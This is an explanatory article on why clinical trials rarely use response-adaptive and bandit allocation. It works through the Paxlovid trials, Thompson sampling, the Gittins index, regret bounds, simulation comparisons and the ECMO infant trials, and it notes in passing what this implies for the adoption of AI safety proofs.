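# Why clinical trials rarely use bandit and response-adaptive designs, and what that suggests for formal AI safety guarantees

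## How a clinical trial assigns patients and judges a treatment

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Investigators divide patients among two or more treatments, called arms. One arm is usually a control, such as a placebo or the care patients would receive anyway. In most trials, a computer assigns each patient to an arm at random, with probabilities that stay fixed throughout the trial. In response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), those probabilities change during the trial according to how earlier patients fared, usually in favour of the arm that is doing better. Statisticians have studied RAR since 1933, but few trials use it.

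### An ordinary trial, from protocol to verdict

In 2021 Pfizer tested Paxlovid, an antiviral pill for COVID-19, in a trial called EPIC-HR. Like every trial, it had a protocol, a document that fixes in advance who may enter, what they receive, what the investigators measure and how they will analyse it. EPIC-HR enrolled unvaccinated adults with symptoms, a positive test and a raised risk of severe disease. It used equal randomisation, meaning each patient had the same chance of receiving five days of Paxlovid or five days of placebo. The trial was also double-blind, meaning neither patients nor doctors knew who had received which. The primary outcome, the measure on which a trial's main conclusion is based, was hospital admission for COVID-19 or death from any cause within 28 days. Blinding mattered for this outcome because a doctor who knew that a feverish patient was on placebo might have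 been quicker to admit them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the main result when it approved the drug. Of 977 patients on Paxlovid, 0.9% went to hospital or died; of 989 on placebo, 6.5% did, FDA reported. The gap is 5.6 percentage points. A statistical test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap that large if the drug did nothing. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, give a common version for outcomes of the yes-or-no kind, which divides the gap by its standard error:

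Z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/N₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/N₁ ]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the event rates in the control and treatment arms, and N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of patients in those arms. With EPIC-HR's rounded percentages, the standard error is 0.84 percentage points, so the difference between the arms is about 6.7 standard errors, compared with the usual threshold of 1.96. The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. FDA (2023) gives the interval for EPIC-HR as 4.0 to 7.3 percentage points.

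The threshold limits type I error, the mistake of concluding that a treatment works when it does not. Confirmatory trials, the late-stage tests of whether a treatment works, usually cap the probability of this error at 0.05 or 0.025. At 0.025, a company that ran forty trials of ineffective pills could expect one to succeed.

Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it depends heavily on how many patients take part. Butler, Pinto and colleagues (2026) reported two later trials of Paxlovid, PANORAMIC in Britain and CanTreatCOVID in Canada. The Canadian investigators calculated that 2,981 patients per arm would give 90% power to detect a fall in hospital admissions and deaths from 5% to 3.3%. They enrolled only 716 in all before the trial closed because recruitment was slow and the drug supply ended. The British team first planned for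 5,300 patients per arm, which would give 90% power to detect a fall from 3% to 2%. When events proved rarer than expected, they cut the target to 1,438, which gave 80% power only if the drug prevented about three quarters of events. A trial with "80% power" may therefore have little chance of detecting a modest benefit.

An interim analysis is a planned look at the accumulating data before a trial ends. In EPIC-HR's interim analysis of patients treated within three days of their first symptoms, 3 of 389 on Paxlovid had gone to hospital or died, against 27 of 385 on placebo. The review *Paxlovid* reports these figures with slight errors. *Antiviral Drugs and Vaccines for Omicron Variant* gives the final count for the same group as 5 of 697 against 44 of 682, so the estimate barely changed. Interim estimates are not always this stable. Every extra look makes a striking result more likely to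 occur by chance, and a trial that stops on a striking result tends to overstate the effect.

Reviewing interim results also risks breaking the blinding, so a data monitoring committee reviews them. Its members are outsiders with no role in running the trial, and they see results by arm while the sponsor, doctors and patients do not. If the committee recommends continuing, the sponsor can do so without seeing any interim results. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that regulators and industry from several regions wrote together, describes this arrangement.

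A trial like EPIC-HR comes late in a drug's development. Phase I trials look for a safe dose, which in cancer often means the dose at which about 20% to 33% of patients have unacceptable side effects. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes one such cancer trial that needed 37 patients. Phase II trials explore whether the treatment seems to work and at what dose, and phase III trials try to confirm that it works. Developers sometimes merge phases. For Paxlovid, Pfizer (2023) submitted nine phase I studies and four combined phase II/III studies, with EPIC-HR as the pivotal one.

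The regulator then decides whether to approve the treatment, and it considers more than the primary outcome. US law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness and a demonstration of safety, and the FDA weighs benefits against risks for the intended patients. Two sister trials of EPIC-HR, one in people at lower risk and one in people exposed at home to an infected person, missed their primary outcomes. Paxlovid also interacts dangerously with several common medicines. Pfizer's *FDA Advisory Committee Votes in Support of Favorable Benefit-Risk Profile* (2023) reports that the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 1 that the balance of benefits and risks was favourable for adults at high risk. The FDA approved Paxlovid for treating those adults, but not for prevention.

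### Why trials randomise

The statistician R. A. Fisher developed randomisation for experiments in general, and A. Bradford Hill brought it into medicine with a 1946 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* describes this as the first randomised clinical trial. The alternative was to let doctors choose who got the new drug and compare those patients with the rest. But doctors' choices are often connected with how the patient is likely to do. An analyst can adjust for recorded differences between the groups, such as age, but not for differences that nobody noticed.

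Paxlovid's later history illustrates the problem. Pfizer told the FDA that observational studies, which compare people who happened to take the drug with people who did not, showed strong protection even in highly vaccinated populations. When Butler and colleagues randomised mostly vaccinated adults in a British trial, 14 of 1,698 on Paxlovid went to hospital or died, against 11 of 1,673 on usual care. With only 25 events, the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a real benefit. The British patients at the very highest risk could also get treatment outside the trial, so the trial and the observational studies may partly describe different people. Still, the observational studies cannot rule out that the people who took the drug were already more likely to stay well, and the randomised trial largely can.

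Randomisation ensures that any difference between the groups at the outset, known or unknown, is due to chance. One arm can still get more of the frail patients, particularly in a small trial, but the test and the confidence interval allow for such chance differences.

Randomisation also takes the choice of treatment away from the doctor, provided that the doctor cannot guess the next assignment. Many trials randomise in blocks so that the arms stay about equal in size. *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* describes how a recruiter who notices that the control arm has more patients can guess that the next patient will get the new treatment, and may then, perhaps without meaning to, enrol someone unusually healthy or unusually sick. Trials guard against this by keeping the sequence on a central computer that reveals each assignment only after the patient has joined.

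### Letting earlier outcomes set the odds

Now change one part of this machinery. Under equal randomisation in a two-arm trial, patient number 900 has a one-half chance of each treatment whatever happened to the 899 before. Under RAR the chance depends on what happened to them. In the notation of Robertson and colleagues, the probability that patient i receives treatment k is

πₖ,ᵢ = Pr(patient i gets k | assignments and outcomes of patients 1 to i − 1)

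and it must stay above zero for every arm, so that no assignment is ever certain.

EPIC-HR shows roughly what changing the odds during a trial could gain and lose. Suppose the computer had kept even odds for the first half of the 1,966 patients in the FDA's analysis, then switched to three to one in favour of Paxlovid because patients on placebo were doing badly. About 246 fewer people would have received placebo and, at the event rates the trial found, there would have been about 14 fewer hospital admissions or deaths. The unequal arms would have made the confidence interval about an eighth wider, but the drug was effective enough that its benefit would still have been clear. A real rule would have prevented somewhat fewer admissions or deaths, since each outcome took up to 28 days to arrive.

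This trade between earning and learning is an example of the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces several machines that pay out at unknown rates. Any coin the gambler puts in the machine that looks best can't be used to test whether another is better. The gambler must choose a machine for each coin so as to win the most in total, while learning which machine is best. If the machines are treatments and the coins are patients, the same problem describes a trial whose only aim is to treat its own patients well.

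RAR and bandit methods overlap but are not the same. Many solutions to the bandit problem are deterministic, meaning they always pick the same arm given the same data. The simplest deterministic rule, play-the-winner, gives the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure. Anyone who knows the last result then knows the next assignment, which again tempts the recruiter to influence who gets which treatment. The FDA draft discourages such rules in confirmatory trials for that reason. RAR still assigns patients randomly, and it can also serve aims other than the welfare of the patients in the trial, such as maximizing power for a particular comparison.

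Several other designs also adjust a trial as it goes, and discussions of "adaptive trials" often lump them together with RAR.

| Design | What changes during the trial | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Response-adaptive randomisation | The odds of each arm for the next patient | Outcomes of earlier patients |
| Group sequential design | Whether the trial continues | Outcomes at planned interim analyses |
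| Dropping an arm | Which treatments remain in the trial | Outcomes at planned interim analyses |
| Covariate-adaptive allocation | The assignment of the next patient | Baseline characteristics such as age, never outcomes |

Dropping an arm is the closest method to RAR, since it cuts that arm's probability to zero in a single step. Covariate-adaptive allocation can also shift the odds from patient to patient, but it does so to keep the arms alike, regardless of which treatment is doing better. A trial described as "adaptive" may not use RAR at all. PANORAMIC's investigators call it an adaptive platform trial, meaning that treatments can be added or removed under one continuing protocol, but eligible patients had the same chance of receiving each treatment available to them.

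### A large theory with few users

RAR seems to have been the first adaptive design, and it has attracted mathematicians ever since. Robertson and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to it, call its uptake in trials "disproportionately low" given the theoretical interest it has generated. In machine learning, by contrast, a Bayesian form of the same method is very popular. Statisticians who work on trials disagree sharply about whether the neglect is a mistake. Robertson and colleagues quote Peter Thall, who advises anyone offered the method to "Just Say No", and others who hold that optimal versions often beat equal randomisation on both efficiency and ethics.

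It is not well established that bandit and response-adaptive designs are provably better, or that institutions have passed over them for ninety years. If both claims were true, they would be discouraging for anyone who hopes a mathematical proof will get an AI safety technique adopted.

Whether a design that helps trial participants but serves later patients less well is "better" depends on how one weighs the two groups. The 14 people in the EPIC-HR example would have gained from adaptation. But by Pfizer's estimate more than 11 million people had taken Paxlovid by the end of 2022, and they needed a reliable answer from the trial. "Power" also has several meanings when a trial tests several treatments. It can mean the chance of detecting one particular effective treatment, at least one of them, or all of them, and a rule can do well on one measure and badly on another.

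Response-adaptive designs are not entirely unused, since some well-known cancer trials, including I-SPY 2 and BATTLE, adapted their randomisation to outcomes. Burnett and colleagues find that uptake has been slow for adaptive designs in general, which they attribute to unfamiliarity, missing software and funding rules poorly suited to uncertain designs. Those obstacles would hold back any unfamiliar design, whatever its mathematical merits.

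## What the mathematics of adaptive allocation proves, and for which goal

Statisticians have proved several allocation rules optimal, but for different goals, such as the number of patients treated successfully or the power of the final test. A small example shows how much these goals can differ. In a two-arm trial of 200 patients, the control treatment succeeds in 30% of patients and the new one in 50%, but the investigators don't know these rates.

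### Thompson sampling and the urn

In 1933 William R. Thompson suggested matching the odds of each treatment to the probability that it is the best one. Statisticians now call this Thompson sampling. The calculation is Bayesian: it starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is before the trial, and updates it as outcomes arrive. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, an arm with s successes and f failures has the updated distribution Beta(s + 1, f + 1). This curve peaks at the observed success rate and narrows as patients accumulate. The next patient gets the new treatment with probability

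q = Pr(p₁ > p₀ | outcomes so far)

where p₀ and p₁ are the true success rates of the control and the new treatment.

Suppose ten patients in each arm have finished, with three successes on the control and five on the new treatment. Then q is about 0.81, so the next patient has an 81% chance of the new treatment. Those are lopsided odds to set on the evidence of twenty people. In 2007 Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a softer version:

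π = qᶜ / [qᶜ + (1 − q)ᶜ]

Setting c to 1 gives Thompson's rule, and setting it to 0 gives equal randomisation. With c at ½, the 81% falls to 67%. Thall and Wathen also suggested letting c rise from 0 to ½ over the course of the trial.

Thompson sampling is proven to keep the number of lost successes as low as any rule can, but the proof covers only very long trials. Robertson and colleagues note that in a trial of ordinary size, only dynamic programming maximises the expected number of successes. This method works backwards from the last patient, finding the best choice for every possible set of earlier results.

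The randomised play-the-winner rule, which Wei and Durham published in 1978, needs no prior. It starts with an urn holding one ball for each treatment. For each patient, the computer draws a ball, assigns the matching treatment and puts the ball back. It then adds a ball for the same treatment after a success, or for the other treatment after a failure. In a long trial, the share of patients on the new treatment settles at (1 − p₀) / [(1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁)], which is 58% in the example. The rule is easy to explain, but Wei and Durham did not derive it from any goal.

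### The Gittins index

If one accepts a particular goal, the bandit problem has an exact solution, which Gittins and Jones published in 1974. Let Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on be the outcomes of successive patients, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The goal is to maximise

E[Y₀ + dY₁ + d²Y₂ + …]

where d is a discount factor below 1. With the common choice of 0.99, each patient counts 1% less than the one before, so a patient a hundred places further back counts a little over a third as much.

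Comparing every possible policy soon becomes impossible, because the number of possible histories explodes. Gittins and Jones proved that there is no need. One can score each arm separately, using only its own results, and give the next patient whichever arm scores highest. The score is

G(s, f) = max over τ of E[discounted successes up to τ] / E[discounted patients up to τ]

where τ is a rule for when to give up on the arm. The score also has a plainer meaning. It is the success rate that a fully understood treatment would need in order to be exactly as attractive as this uncertain one.

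*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives values for d = 0.99. An untried arm scores 0.870, although its expected success rate is only 0.5. The difference is the value of what would be learned from its first patients. An arm with one success and two failures scores 0.673, while an arm with five successes and five failures scores 0.650. The second arm scores lower despite its better record because there is less left to learn about it.

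The theorem assumes conditions that few trials meet. Each patient's outcome must arrive before the next patient is treated, the success rates must stay constant, the supply of patients must be endless, and the only goal must be to maximise discounted successes. The theorem does not hold for a trial of fixed size, though Villar and colleagues found that the Gittins rule is close to optimal there too. The rule is also deterministic, like play-the-winner, but statisticians have since developed randomised approximations to it.

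### Regret and the Lai–Robbins bound

Research on bandits in machine learning mostly uses another yardstick, which Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952. Regret is the number of successes lost because some patients did not get the best treatment:

R(T) = T × p* − E[successes among T patients]

where p* is the success rate of the best arm. With two arms, regret equals the gap between the success rates times the expected number of patients on the worse arm. Equal randomisation of the 200 patients has a regret of 0.2 × 100 = 20 successes. With 2,000 patients the regret would be 200, because half of them always get the worse treatment.

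A good adaptive rule does far better, but there is a limit. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any rule that performs well whatever the true success rates must keep trying the worse arm. To "perform well" here means that regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of T. If the control is the worse arm, the expected number of patients on it must in the long run reach at least

ln T / D, where D = p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]

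D is small when the two success rates are close and therefore hard to tell apart. For rates of 30% and 50%, D is 0.082, which gives about 12 ln T patients on the worse arm and a regret of about 2.4 ln T successes. Making the trial ten times larger adds only about 28 patients to the worse arm. Thompson sampling achieves this minimum in the long run.

The bound is of little use for a trial of 200 people, but it shows why low regret and high power conflict. The precision of a comparison depends mostly on the size of its smaller arm. By the formula, a rule that met the bound in a trial of 10,000 patients would put about 112 of them on the worse treatment. The trial would then measure the difference between the treatments about as precisely as an equally randomised trial of 480 patients.

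### Aiming for a chosen split

Other statisticians started from the final test and asked how to divide the patients between the arms. For a trial of fixed size, the split that gives the test the most power is Neyman allocation. The share of patients on the new treatment is

ρ = √[p₁(1 − p₁)] / {√[p₀(1 − p₀)] + √[p₁(1 − p₁)]}

so the arm with the more variable outcomes gets more patients. Many trialists believe that a 1:1 split always maximises power. Villar and Jacko, in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials*, call this a myth, since it holds only when outcomes vary equally in both arms. But the most powerful split can be an unattractive one. If the success rates were 70% and 90%, Neyman allocation would send 60% of patients to the worse treatment.

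In 2001 Rosenberger, Stallard, Ivanova, Harper and Ricks posed the problem differently. They fixed the power and minimised the expected number of failures. The solution, known by their initials as RSIHR, is

ρ = √p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁)

and it always favours the better arm. Both formulas depend on the true success rates, so a trial has to estimate the rates as it goes and steer towards the current estimate of the target. One procedure for this is the doubly adaptive biased coin design. Its proofs say that the actual split approaches the target as the trial grows.

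The table below treats each target as a fixed split of the 200 patients. Power is calculated at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

| Split | New treatment : control | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 : 100 | 80 | 84% |
| Neyman | 104 : 96 | 81 | 84% |
| RSIHR | 113 : 87 | 83 | 84% |
| Long-run play-the-winner | 117 : 83 | 83 | 83% |
| 80:20 towards the better arm | 160 : 40 | 92 | 68% |

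In this example, the splits that preserve power add at most about three successes. A trial can add many more only by giving up power.

### Counting the patients outside the trial

Whether the 80:20 split produces more successes overall than an equal split depends on how many people will need the treatment after the trial. A fixed split keeps the arithmetic easy, though a real adaptive rule would start near even odds and might favor the worse treatment for a while. Suppose every later patient gets the new treatment if the trial succeeds and the control if it fails. Moving from an equal to an 80:20 split lowers the trial's chance of success by 16 percentage points, so each later patient loses, on average, 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032 of a success. With more than 12 / 0.032 = 375 later patients, these losses outweigh the 12 successes gained inside the trial.

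With 10,000 later patients, the unequal split gains 12 successes in the trial and loses 320 afterward. In a disease so rare that only 100 patients will follow, it still gains 12 but loses only about 3. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* likewise argues that treating participants well should come first when a trial includes a large share of the people who have the disease.

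A trial's patient horizon is the number of people who stand to benefit from its conclusions, both during the trial and afterwards. Nobody knows this number exactly, but its order of magnitude is often clear, and Robertson and colleagues complain that designers almost never take it into account. To include it in the bandit model, Villar and Jacko suggest optimising over the whole patient population instead of the trial alone, assuming that everyone treated afterwards gets the arm chosen at the end. The optimal rule then tends to use more patients for learning, because more people can benefit from what is learned.

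### How the Gittins rule performs in a two-arm trial

Villar and colleagues simulated two-arm trials with success rates of 30% and 50%. They chose 148 patients so that equal randomisation would have about 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and they ran each design 10,000 times. Equal randomisation produced 59.2 successes on average, with 81% power. The Gittins rule produced 70.2 successes on average, close to the 74 expected if everyone got the better treatment, but its power was 36%.

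The power fell because the Gittins rule assigned only an average of 19 patients to the control. Under the same assumptions as before, about 125 later patients would be enough to cancel the 11 successes gained.

The Gittins rule abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of the simulated trials, so later doctors who adopted whichever treatment it settled on would almost always choose well. But with such low power, the trial usually could not prove that treatment better by the standard test. Regulators want that proof because a rule that always picks a winner will pick one even when the new treatment is no better than the old. The bandit model's assumptions do not include this requirement.

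Less extreme rules lost much less power. The softened Thompson rule, with c rising to ½, had 80% power and 64.9 successes. Part of that power came from a slightly higher false-positive rate, 6.6% against 5.2% for equal randomisation, so the true loss of power was somewhat larger.

### The dispute over two-arm trials

Korn and Freidlin (2011), in *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, tested whether even Thall and Wathen's softened rule was worth using. They simulated phase II and phase III trials that compared a new treatment with a control and had quick yes-or-no outcomes. They compared the rule with fixed 1:1 and 2:1 randomisation on required sample size and number of treatment failures, and found that it had no benefit over 1:1. With success rates of 20% and 40%, for example, 1:1 randomisation led to an average of 92.4 failures, while two versions of the adaptive rule led to 92.9 and 93.5.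 Korn and Freidlin recommended a fixed 2:1 split if the prospect of getting the new treatment would attract patients much faster.

One might suspect that they had simply picked a poor rule. Yuan and Yin (2011), in *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, therefore calculated the most that any adaptive rule could achieve in such a trial at the same power. The best possible split is RSIHR, and compared with 1:1 randomisation it reduces expected failures by at most the fraction

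1 − [√p₁(1 − p₁) + √p₀(1 − p₀)]² / {[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] × [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₀)]}

where each square root covers only the p that follows it. For 20% and 40% this is about 3%, and for 30% and 50% it is 1.6%. When the new treatment's success rate was up to half as high again as the control's, Yuan and Yin found that the possible saving was typically under 1%.

Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu wrote a reply in 2011 that missed the journal's deadline for letters and was eventually published in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*. They simulated a doubly adaptive biased coin design aimed at the RSIHR split, and adjusted the size of each trial until it had 80% power. With success rates of 20% and 35%, equal randomisation needed 219 patients and had 159 failures, while the adaptive design needed 210 patients and had 150 failures.

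That saving of almost 6% exceeds the roughly 2% that the formula allows for those rates. The formula is an approximation for large trials, so small-sample effects may explain some of the difference, as may simulation error. Zhu and colleagues also don't report type I error for these simulations, so we can't tell whether their adaptive design gained power by allowing more false positives. Even if the reported saving is accurate, the design avoids only nine failures in a trial of more than two hundred people.

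How adaptive allocation compares with equal randomisation depends greatly on whether the trials have equal size or equal power. In the example with 200 patients, a fixed 80:20 split would need about 296 patients to regain 84% power, and the expected failures in the trial would rise from 120 to 160, which is much worse by Korn and Freidlin's measure. But the extra 96 people are ill whether or not they join a trial. If they are instead treated after an equally randomised trial of 200, according to its result, the full 296 people have about 125 expected successes, against 136 in the larger 80:20 trial. Later patients are equally well served by either design. A real adaptive rule would achieve less than the fixed split, which favours the better treatment from the start, and a larger trial also costs more. Still, counting failures inside trials of different sizes can make adaptation look worse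 than it is for patients.

Korn and Freidlin recommend a fixed 2:1 split, but Sofía Villar, who edited the rediscovered reply, observes that their simulations never include a case where the control is the better treatment. In that case, a fixed 2:1 split gives two thirds of the patients the worse treatment throughout the trial.

Donald Berry, a leading advocate of Bayesian adaptive trials, replied to Korn and Freidlin in an editorial published alongside their paper, saying he saw much more potential in trials with several arms. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2021) credits him with disproving their conclusion. That seems too strong, since success with several arms would not contradict a finding about two. Berry also had a commercial interest, because he co-owned Berry Consultants, a company that designs adaptive trials, as he disclosed in *Can Bayesian Design Streamline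 Our Sluggish Clinical Trial System?* (2011). Yet the company now largely agrees with Korn and Freidlin about two-arm trials. Its statistician Kert Viele writes in *Response Adaptive Randomization* (2026) that "we still avoid RAR in two arm settings", with exceptions where the welfare of the trial's own patients is unusually important, such as a trial in children with respiratory distress.

### The risk of favouring the worse arm

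An adaptive rule can do well on average and still do badly in individual trials. If the better treatment has a few early failures by chance, the rule may assign fewer patients to it and take a long time to recover. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (Thall, Fox and Wathen, 2015) reports that in two-arm trials of up to 200 patients, Thompson sampling had as much as a 43% chance of giving the worse arm over 20 more patients than the better one.

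Robertson and colleagues repeated the exercise with a wider set of rules and without early stopping. The table gives their results for 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Rule | Expected successes | Chance that the worse arm gets over 20 more patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation in blocks | 60 | 0% |
| Equal randomisation by coin flips | 60 | 6.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% |
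| Thall and Wathen's rule, c rising to ½ | 63 | 3.8% |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 61 | 1.1% |
| Biased coin aimed at RSIHR | 61 | 0.3% |

The warning therefore holds for Thompson sampling but not for every adaptive rule. The rules that rarely go wrong also gain little, one extra success in this case. The risk of assigning many more patients to the worse treatment shrinks as the difference between treatments grows. Once the better treatment succeeded in more than about 40% of patients, coin flips were more likely than any of the adaptive rules to produce such an imbalance. The risk is high when the treatments are nearly equal, but then a patient loses little by getting the worse one.

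Larger trials reduce the risk but do not remove it. In simulated trials of 654 patients, enough for equal randomisation to reach 80% power, Thompson sampling averaged 220 successes, compared with 196 under equal randomisation. But in 4.2% of simulations it assigned over 65 more patients to the inferior arm than to the better one, and in the worst 2.5% the difference was at least 356.

### Trials with several arms

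In a two-arm trial, every extra patient on the new treatment is one fewer on the control. With several new treatments, a trial can assign fewer patients to those doing badly without shrinking the control group. It can therefore give more participants a better treatment and gain statistical power at the same time.

Villar and colleagues simulated trials of 423 patients with a control and three new treatments. One new treatment succeeded in 50% of patients, while the other two and the control succeeded in 30%. They also tested the controlled Gittins design, a modified rule that assigns every fourth patient to the control and uses the Gittins index to allocate the rest among the new treatments. Power meant the chance of detecting the better treatment.

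| Rule | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 148 | 81% |
| Softened Thompson sampling | 172 | 88% |
| Gittins index | 198 | 43% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182 | 93% |

The modified rule lost 16 of the 50 successes that the pure Gittins rule had gained, but had more than twice the pure rule's power. It produced more successes than equal randomisation and had higher power.

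Viele explains why the control arm matters with a trial of 500 patients and five arms. With 100 patients in each arm, the variance of the comparison between a treatment and the control is proportional to 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020. If the trial instead assigns 300 patients to the best arm and only 50 to the control, the figure rises to 1/300 + 1/50 = 0.023. The comparison is then less precise even though it includes 350 patients instead of 200. If the control had kept its 100 patients and the best arm had grown to 250, the figure would have been 0.014.

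This may explain why studies of trials with several arms have reached opposite conclusions. In 2017 Wathen and Thall simulated five-arm trials and found that several common adaptive rules were much less likely than equal randomisation to select the superior treatments. Korn and Freidlin found that a four-arm adaptive trial needed more patients. Both studies used versions of Thall and Wathen's rule, and Viele cites the five-arm study as an example of what goes wrong when a trial does not protect its control arm. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations in which a different kind of rule, a biased coin design targeting a three-arm version of RSIHR, raised power by 2 to 4 percentage points.

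In a small trial, adaptive allocation may give up little power because even equal randomisation has little. Villar and colleagues also simulated a rare disease trial with 80 patients and four arms, whose success rates ranged from 30% to 60%. Equal randomisation produced 36 successes and had only 30% power. The controlled Gittins design did slightly better on both, with 38 successes and 35% power. The Whittle index, a version of the Gittins index for trials of fixed length, produced almost 43 successes but had 10% power.

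With several arms, the advantage also depends on the trial's goal. If the aim is to find the best treatment and compare it with the control, it makes sense to assign fewer patients to the weaker arms. If doctors need a firm verdict on every treatment, doing so is a drawback because it makes the results for those arms less certain. Viele suggests that such a trial might do better with constant allocation, dropping each arm once the evidence on it is clear.

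## How often adaptive allocation has been used, from 1985 to 2026

Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, searched for every trial that had planned to use RAR, and the earliest they found dates from 1985. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a kind of artificial lung, on twelve newborns who were close to death. Statisticians had been publishing adaptive rules for half a century by then, and this trial made one of them famous. They were still arguing about the trial in the 2020s.

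### The Michigan trial

An ECMO machine drains blood from near the heart, adds oxygen to it and pumps it back, which lets the infant's lungs rest. Robert Bartlett, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues had already tried it on 55 infants whom doctors expected to die. Of the 40 who weighed more than 2 kg, 28 survived.

Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, used the randomised play-the-winner rule, which draws each assignment from an urn, because they wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants. Conditions were close to ideal for the rule. Doctors usually knew within days whether an infant would live, so each result could influence the next draw. The team also expected about 90% of infants to survive with ECMO and 10% without it, a difference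 large enough to detect with very few patients.

The trial enrolled only infants who had at least an 80% chance of dying despite the best conventional treatment. The urn started with one ball for each treatment, and each result added a ball for the treatment it favoured.

| Infant | ECMO balls : conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment drawn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO | Lived |
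| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO | Lived |
| 4 to 9 | 4 : 1 rising to 9 : 1 | 80% to 90% | ECMO | All lived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | 91% | ECMO | Lived |

The protocol ended randomisation once the urn had gained ten balls of one kind, which happened after the tenth infant. Two more infants then received ECMO without a draw. All eleven infants who received ECMO survived, and the one infant who received conventional care died.

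Such a lopsided result was fairly likely under this design. If ECMO always worked and conventional care always failed, the urn would assign at most one of the first ten infants to conventional care about 36% of the time. Bartlett and colleagues later conceded that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each lowers the probability to 13%.

They nevertheless concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival", though much of their evidence came from patients outside the trial. Before the hospital had ECMO, more than 90% of infants who met the entry criteria had died there. In the months after the trial, eight more eligible infants received ECMO and lived, while two did not receive it and died. Counting those in the trial, 19 infants in a row had survived on ECMO, which implies, with 99% confidence, a survival rate of at least 78.5%. If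 the old death rate still applied to conventional care, ECMO was plainly better and a control group was hardly necessary, but the trial had only one control infant, too few to show whether that rate had changed.

There were reasons to doubt the old rates. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) notes that another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar lung condition survived on gentler ventilation. Critics also pointed out that the one infant who received conventional care in Michigan was the sickest in the trial.

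### One trial, five p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the new treatment as the one observed, if the treatment makes no difference. Statisticians usually ask for 0.05 or less. Begg (1990), in *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials*, compared five p-values for the same twelve infants.

| How the analysis treats the trial | p-value |
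|---|---|
| As if a fair coin had assigned each infant | 0.001 |
| Uses the urn, and holds the order of deaths and survivals fixed | 0.051 |
| Ignores the urn, and holds fixed the number of deaths and the size of each group | 0.083 |
| Uses the urn, and holds fixed the number of deaths and the size of each group | 0.28 |
| Uses the urn, and holds fixed the order of deaths and survivals and the size of each group | 0.62 |

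The 0.083 is the easiest figure to follow. Of the twelve infants, one died and one received conventional care. If each infant was equally likely to receive conventional care, the chance that the one who received it was also the one who died is 1/12.

L. J. Wei, who had helped to invent the urn rule, calculated the 0.051. The calculation supposes that the treatments are equivalent, so the second infant would have died and the other eleven would have lived whatever they received, and only the draws were random. The probability that the urn would assign all eleven survivors to ECMO is then 0.051, the sum of 1/26 with the dying infant on conventional care and 1/78 with that infant on ECMO too. This treats all twelve assignments as draws from the urn, but the urn assigned only ten of the infants. For those ten, the same calculation gives 0.064.

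Begg's p-value of 0.62 seems far too high for a trial in which everyone on one treatment lived and the only patient on the other died. It is so high because the analysis also holds the group sizes fixed, so that exactly one infant gets conventional care, and then calculates how often that infant would be the one who died. Had the second infant died on ECMO instead, the urn would have gained a conventional ball, and several later infants would probably have received conventional care. So when only one infant receives conventional care, that infant is likely to be the one who died, even if the treatments are equivalent. Most of the evidence is in the unequal group sizes, which this analysis discards by treating them as fixed.

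The choice between these p-values depends on which hypothetical repetitions of the trial are considered relevant, and more data from the same trial could not have settled that. In *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990) used the Michigan data to argue that the analysis should account for the design, and preferred methods that do not hold the group sizes fixed.

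Ware and a colleague also objected that the protocol chose the treatment with the better record, so it would choose the new treatment half the time even if the two were equally good. Donald Berry, the advocate of Bayesian trials, replied that this error rate averages over results that never occurred. He thought the trial and the earlier patients together already gave ample evidence for ECMO.

### The Harvard and British trials

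Ware and his medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals were not convinced, and in February 1986 they began their own trial, which had two stages. In the first, they randomised infants in blocks of four, with even odds, until four had died on one treatment. In the second, every infant would receive the other treatment.

The first stage ended after 19 infants. All nine on ECMO had survived, compared with six of the ten on conventional care. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 of them survived.

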